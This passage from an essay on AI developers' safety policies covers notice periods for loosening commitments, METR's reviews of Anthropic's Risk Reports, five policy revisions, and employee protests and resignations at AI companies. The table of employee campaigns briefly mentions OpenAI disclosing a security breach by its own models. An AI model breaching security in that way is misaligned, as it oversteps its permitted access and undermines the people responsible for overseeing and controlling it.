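| Newsletters and raters | Public documents, filings and leaks | Anything | Sometimes a public reply |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Internal data and private reports | Findings, with narrow redactions | No policy change |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Findings, with redactions and possible delays | No policy change |

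Two METR reviews of the August Risk Report show how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review. They saw little beyond the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out sixteen days later and drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

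In its later review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic attributed the decision to its expectations for future models, and an earlier filing had warned that it might meet the threshold soon. But the review made it much harder for Anthropic to keep denying that it had met the threshold.

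Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable," and a heavily redacted Risk Report covering it must get a full outside review. An embedded evaluator may therefore have the most influence where a company has already promised to act if a certain fact is true, because the evaluator can help establish that fact. If the company loosens the promise itself, the evaluator may have no fact to establish.

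No known published agreement entitles these evaluators to see a policy revision before the public does, or to delay one. Their work is mainly about models and risks, but they could still help with a notice period. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days of receiving it, which suggests how long a serious assessment of a loosening might take. OpenAI's right to request delays would be a problem, because a review that arrived after the effective date would help critics little.

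### Five versions in 134 days

Frequent revisions can also give watchers too much to read. Anthropic followed version 3.0 with four more versions, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. The classifications below are judgments, and Anthropic describes several of the changes as clarifications.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; added Risk Reports and a roadmap | Mostly loosening |
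| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the AI research threshold; confirmed that Anthropic may pause | Disputable |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons; changed the rules for reports on single models | Disputable |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the AI research threshold and staff access; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

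Anthropic's descriptions of version 3.1 differ slightly. On its web page, Anthropic says that neither of the two main updates significantly changes the substance. In the changelog attached to the policy, it describes the changes as mostly clarifications but says the new threshold involves "some substantive changes." For version 3.3, Anthropic says the new weapons threshold, which now concerns models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, better tracks the threat. Judging whether this change raised or lowered the threshold would take considerable knowledge of weapons programs.

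The changes to the AI research threshold show how hard it is to track one rule through several revisions. Version 2.1 had two thresholds, one for a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, defined as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of AI progress. That is probably harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate at which AI improves.

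In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so AI development advances by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means getting two years of progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

In version 3.4, Anthropic then specified that progress must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to 3 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9, AI would have doubled the pace, since two years at the slower rate also give 3 × 3 = 9. This would not count, because doubling the earlier rate of 9 means reaching 81.

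Anthropic justified the revision by saying the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, progress might continue at the same speed rather than accelerate. This reason is coherent, but the revision removed one way to meet the threshold when the company's models were getting close to it. METR's finding concerned models that existed a week after the revision, so with 30 days' notice the older, less precise wording would still have applied to them. However, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met 125 days after adopting it, so the revision had not made the threshold impossible to meet.

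The change to staff access is more clearly a loosening, since it removed a duty. Anthropic said some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. That may well be right, and a large group of 200 or more employees still gets the full text. Their value as a check depends on who they are, and the policy does not specify how Anthropic will choose them.

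Version 3.4 also includes two smaller changes that are easy to overlook. A Risk Report may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so it can leave out a model released in the meantime. Outside reviewers may also divide a report among themselves, as long as at least one reads each part. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it means no single reviewer has to assess the whole argument.

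If all five versions had come with 30 days' notice, two would have been pending at once for only three days in late April and three days in late May. With 90 days, three would have been pending at once for most of the time between late April and late July. With 180 days, all five would have been pending at once from July 8 to August 23. Critics would have been comparing drafts that amended other drafts while an older policy remained in force.

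Readers would also have had to follow Anthropic's separate roadmap. On October 19, Anthropic removed the roadmap's goal of matching all the participants in its public bug bounty at finding weaknesses in its filters. It did so because it had met the goal almost three months early. A tracker would still have recorded a deleted safety goal, and someone would have had to read the explanation to learn that the goal had been met.

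Notice would have prevented some of this clutter. The unclear passages that led to version 3.1 could have come up while version 3.0 was still a proposal, and Anthropic could have fixed them then. If the rule had applied only to versions 3.0 and 3.4, which contain the clearest loosenings, notice periods of up to 134 days would not have overlapped. Version 3.4 would still have been difficult to handle, because it combined weaker duties with a stronger one, the disclosure of redactions. A sensible rule would let a developer adopt a stronger duty immediately and make only the reductions wait.

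## Whether employees would still object when the change takes effect

Outside critics can scrutinize a loosened safety framework, but they can rarely make a developer change it. Employees have a better chance because the company depends on them to build its models. Staff at AI companies have won a large concession within days, and some have kept up a dispute for years. However, current staff do not seem to have published an open letter after any of the loosenings at OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is uncertain how hard they would fight this kind of change.

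### Why staff differ from the public

Employees may learn of a change before the public does. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting violations of its safety framework in February 2026 but did not publish it until March 24.

Employees can sometimes use advance notice to win concessions. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, describes a dispute connected with a company blog post on AI policy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer had previewed the post to employees on June 1, and the article came out four months later. Counting only open letters would miss concessions that employees win in private.

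Once a weakened policy takes effect, some employee has to skip a test the old rules required or approve a release they would have blocked. That gives the employee a new reason to object just when public attention has faded, so a second peak in scrutiny may be more likely inside the company than outside it. This applies less when the change doesn't affect anyone's work at first. For example, Anthropic had no pause under way when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

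Finally, the company needs its staff, though perhaps less than it used to. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in research published in June that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. A developer that can replace departing engineers with AI has less to fear from a walkout. Staff also have little formal organization, since few white-collar workers in Silicon Valley belong to unions (KQED, *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, 2026).

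### Fast and slow mobilization

Some employee campaigns have appeared within days of the event that prompted them, and others have taken months.

| Action | Timing | Signers | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 20, 2023 | 3 days after the board fired Sam Altman | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | OpenAI announced Altman's return the next day |
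| "Right to warn" letter, June 4, 2024 | No single trigger | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to criticize, anonymous reporting, no retaliation | No immediate agreement, but some protections later |
| Former OpenAI employees' court brief, April 11, 2025 | 105 days after OpenAI announced a restructuring | 12 | Keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control | OpenAI agreed 24 days later |
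| "Pacing the Frontier," July 28, 2026 | 7 days after OpenAI disclosed a security breach by its own models | 1,134 on the first day | US support for tools that could slow AI development | Support from company leaders, but no binding measure so far |

The 2023 letter shows how much power employees have when nearly all of them act together. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, signed. Three of those four soon left the board.

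But the staff also had unusually strong reasons to sign. They were protecting their savings as well as their chief executive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loosening a safety policy could instead benefit them financially, since it may let the company release a model sooner and make their shares more valuable. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff would organize over a safety policy, although it is good evidence that they can organize within days.

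Far fewer people signed the "right to warn" letter, and all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. They had reason to be careful. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their complaint that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles, and none accepted all four at the time. Four months later, Anthropic added to its safety framework a limit on non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticize a company. California passed legal protections for AI whistleblowers in September 2025. The letter may not have caused either step, but both gave its thirteen signers some of what they wanted. The signers may have helped bring about lasting rules, but much too slowly to stop a change made with a month's notice.

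The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring is the closest example to a long notice period. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Twelve former employees opposed it in a court brief the following April, and others joined an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On May 5 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

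Former OpenAI employees were still objecting more than three months after the announcement, when the company could still reverse its decision. A 35-day notice period would have ended ten weeks before they filed their brief. But the former employees probably had less influence than the attorneys general, who had legal authority over the nonprofit. No official has similar authority over a voluntary safety framework.

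"Pacing the Frontier" had the most signers of the four. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. About 86 percent of the later total had signed by the end of the first day. That looks like the early rush of signatures on British government petitions, but the organizers had obviously collected many names before they published. It isn't clear how long that took.

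The number of signatories is weak evidence of how many employees would oppose their own company. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and it did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so signing carried little risk for their employees. OpenAI issued a statement supporting the idea, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman had been rattled by the breach and said that developers might have to pace their work, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

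The letter's effect is hard to judge. The chief executives of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, but by then Coxon's resignation had made AI risk a major news story (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

### Google's pledge, seven years later

Google is the best long-run test, because its employees won a pledge and some of them were still there when the company dropped it. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology." The number of signers later passed 4,000, or about 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

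On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Six days later, about nine weeks after the letter became public, it published its AI Principles, including the pledge on weapons. The protest succeeded, but it took longer than a one-month notice period would have allowed.

When Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, the response was much weaker, with no letter on the scale of the one in 2018. Employees criticized the decision on internal message boards, and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, a small union of Google staff, objected that the company had not consulted employees. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the change at a staff meeting the following week.

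Some employees kept objecting, however. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the deleted pledge and partly because of the company's contracts with the Israeli government. Five had reportedly quit over these concerns in the previous two months.

About a year after the deletion, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided." TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had just penalized Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

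Google employees remained concerned after the company deleted the pledge, but they took large-scale action again only when there was a specific deal to oppose. Their earlier protest over Project Maven had also targeted a specific contract. Deleting the pledge did not by itself commit Google to any particular weapon, much as loosening a safety framework may not commit a developer to any particular release.

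The workforce had also changed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 183,000 at the end of 2024. Even if nobody had left, more than half of its employees in 2025 would have joined after the Maven protest. If 10 percent of the original staff had left each year, they would have made up less than a quarter of the 2025 workforce.

Employees who remained at Google had seen what could happen to protesters. In 2019 the company discouraged political debate at work and fired four employee activists. Google said the four had broken its data-security rules, but they said it was punishing them for organizing. The company laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024 but had received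 no meaningful response by August, according to TIME.

These changes happened together, so we can't tell from Google's history which of them mattered most. The Pentagon was also a more accepted customer in Silicon Valley by 2025, and some employees may have changed their minds. Seven years is far longer than any notice period under discussion, and most of these pressures would weaken employee opposition less in a month.

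### What a delay does to staff pressure

Departures matter most when they remove the people who understand the policy. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in the autumn of 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Someone in Robinson's position would be among the first to see how loosening a policy changed things in practice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months.

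Hiring also dilutes opposition, and more so the longer the notice period. Suppose a developer loses 15 percent of its staff and doubles in size each year. About 92 percent of its employees 35 days after the announcement would have been there when it was made, compared with about 66 percent after 180 days. The later arrivals would have joined knowing, or able to find out, that the company planned to loosen its policy, and might be less inclined to object.

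This is a stronger argument against very long notice periods than the decline in public attention, because most of that decline happens in the first two weeks.

Employees lose unvested shares if they leave before a certain date, which gives them a reason to stay quiet or at least to wait. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) notes that Coxon left two months before receiving any equity. Few people would give up that much. If a vesting date fell during a notice period, some employees might wait until it had passed to protest, and a longer notice period would give more of them time to do so.

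Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, filed on October 26, could make employees either less or more willing to object. They may fear that criticism will lower the value of their shares, and companies commonly stop staff from selling for up to six months after a listing. Once they can sell, some will be rich enough to quit or speak freely. A developer that wanted to avoid staff protest would therefore do best to loosen its policy before employees can sell.

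OpenAI once used equity to discourage criticism more directly. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. Even a disputed case like this can frighten colleagues who don't know which account to believe.

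### What protects an objector

Several rules now make it safer for employees to object than it was in 2024. Under its current framework, Anthropic must let employees report possible violations anonymously and protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options must include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. The framework also forbids non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

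However, these channels are for reporting violations, so an employee who thinks a looser rule is reckless has nothing to report if the company follows it. Notice would help a little, because the old policy would remain in force until the effective date and staff could report managers who acted on the new one early.

California's SB 53 would probably also give little help to an employee who organized an open letter against a lawful policy change. It protects employees who tell the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who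 used it.

A stock market listing would give employees some additional protection. American law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which might include falsely describing the company's safeguards to investors. But it would not protect employees who objected when the company openly announced that it was weakening those safeguards.

Employees need access to information as much as legal protection, because they can't object to risks they can't see. Anthropic shares its full Frontier Safety Roadmap with all full-time employees and a redacted version with the public. Since July 2026, though, fewer employees have been able to count on seeing its complete Risk Reports.

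Anthropic's process for those reports could serve as a model for policy changes. The company collects internal criticism of each draft and sends it to the chief executive, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The framework includes no similar commitment for changes to the framework itself, although the board has to approve them. A notice rule could require the company to collect staff comments on a weakened policy and give them to the board before it takes effect. Employees could then object without organizing a public campaign, and the directors could not later claim they had heard no complaints.

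### How movements survive quiet periods

Sociologists have studied how people keep a cause alive when few others are interested. In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), Verta Taylor examined the American women's movement between 1945 and the mid-1960s, when many historians had assumed it barely existed. Taylor found that a small group of feminists had carried on, many of them in the National Woman's Party, which had fought for the vote decades earlier. She called this "abeyance," a holding pattern that lets a movement survive hostility or indifference.

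In Taylor's account, organizations that could do this had five features. Their members stayed for a long time and remained committed even when success was unlikely. The groups admitted few people beyond the most dedicated, let a few people make the decisions, and had a culture of close friendships and shared rituals. These features preserved a network of activists, a set of goals and tactics, and a sense of common identity for the next wave to use. One of those goals was the Equal Rights Amendment, which the party first brought to Congress in 1923 and the larger movement of the 1960s and 1970s took up again.

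The same features have drawbacks. The National Woman's Party was small, and most of its members were white, well-off and aging, so it could preserve a cause but not create a mass movement. Traci Sawyers and David Meyer argued in *Missed Opportunities* (1999) that movements in abeyance also lose chances to influence policy while they are quiet. Critics of a loosened AI safety policy need to avoid this, because if they were quiet when the change took effect, they would miss their chance to influence it.

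Nancy Whittier's *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* (1997) studies radical feminists in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 to 1992. It finds that people who joined at about the same time kept the outlook they had formed then, and that the movement changed mainly because new people replaced old ones. If AI companies are similar, employees who joined when a developer promised to pause may keep caring about that promise, while later recruits may see it as a thing of the past. Opposition would then shrink more because employees leave and are replaced than because they lose interest.

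All of this research concerns years or decades. Employees waiting out a 35-day notice period need only a list of objectors, a way to talk that managers don't control, and an agreement about what to do on the effective date. The Alphabet Workers Union provides something like this at Google. Elsewhere, former employees and outside organizations may have to do more of the organizing, since they don't need the company's permission to meet.

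### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged employees who put safety first to quit. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them.

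Leaving can draw attention, as Coxon's resignation did, but it can also free someone to do more useful work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that political will for restraint was unlikely while outsiders could not see what the companies were doing. Someone who makes that move becomes a long-term outside observer who knows how the company works and no longer depends on it for a salary.

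An employee who resigns in protest when the change is announced can't do so again when it takes effect. By then, the news coverage will probably have faded, and the company will have one fewer critic inside. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have complained most effectively.

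Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues for staying, at least for people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Halberstadt's reasons are that companies can easily replace anyone who refuses such a job, probably with someone who worries less about catastrophe, and that a coordinated resignation later would have more influence than never joining. One commenter disputed both points, saying that in their experience companies struggle to fill these jobs with good people, and most of those who hold them don't "loudly and assertively use their voices."

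The second objection is more damaging for notice periods, because an employee who stays and says nothing does nothing to keep up pressure on the company. Bengio quotes Coxon describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Benton describes former colleagues who are "terrified" but feel that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Douglas (2026) adds in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that people in AI safety put too much effort into cooperating with the companies, and that junior researchers are often cautious about criticizing them.

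In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) objects to the call to quit on different grounds. He supports working for a global pause but thinks it may well fail. He argues that survival could then depend on the more careful companies having a lead and good alignment teams, which mass resignations would weaken. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for that. He still thinks quitting while raising the alarm works, and that anyone helping build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

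Protests have been most effective when some employees resigned and others spoke out while staying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that earlier researchers had quit with similar warnings, but that when Coxon resigned, important employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Without their support, the company could more easily have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy former employee.

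OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave, and hardly any of them had to. Employees could use a notice period similarly, by announcing that they will resign on the effective date unless the company withdraws the change. They would then still work there while the company could reconsider, and reporters would have a reason to return to the story on a known day. Employees who had stated their red lines publicly before taking the job, as Halberstadt advises, would find it harder to abandon such a threat quietly.

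A pledge to resign would need enough signers who are hard to replace and willing to quit. If only a handful signed, they might lose their jobs before the change takes effect. OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft when they threatened to resign, and employees protesting a weaker safety policy would need a comparable alternative, such as jobs at a rival, an evaluator or a nonprofit like Bengio's.
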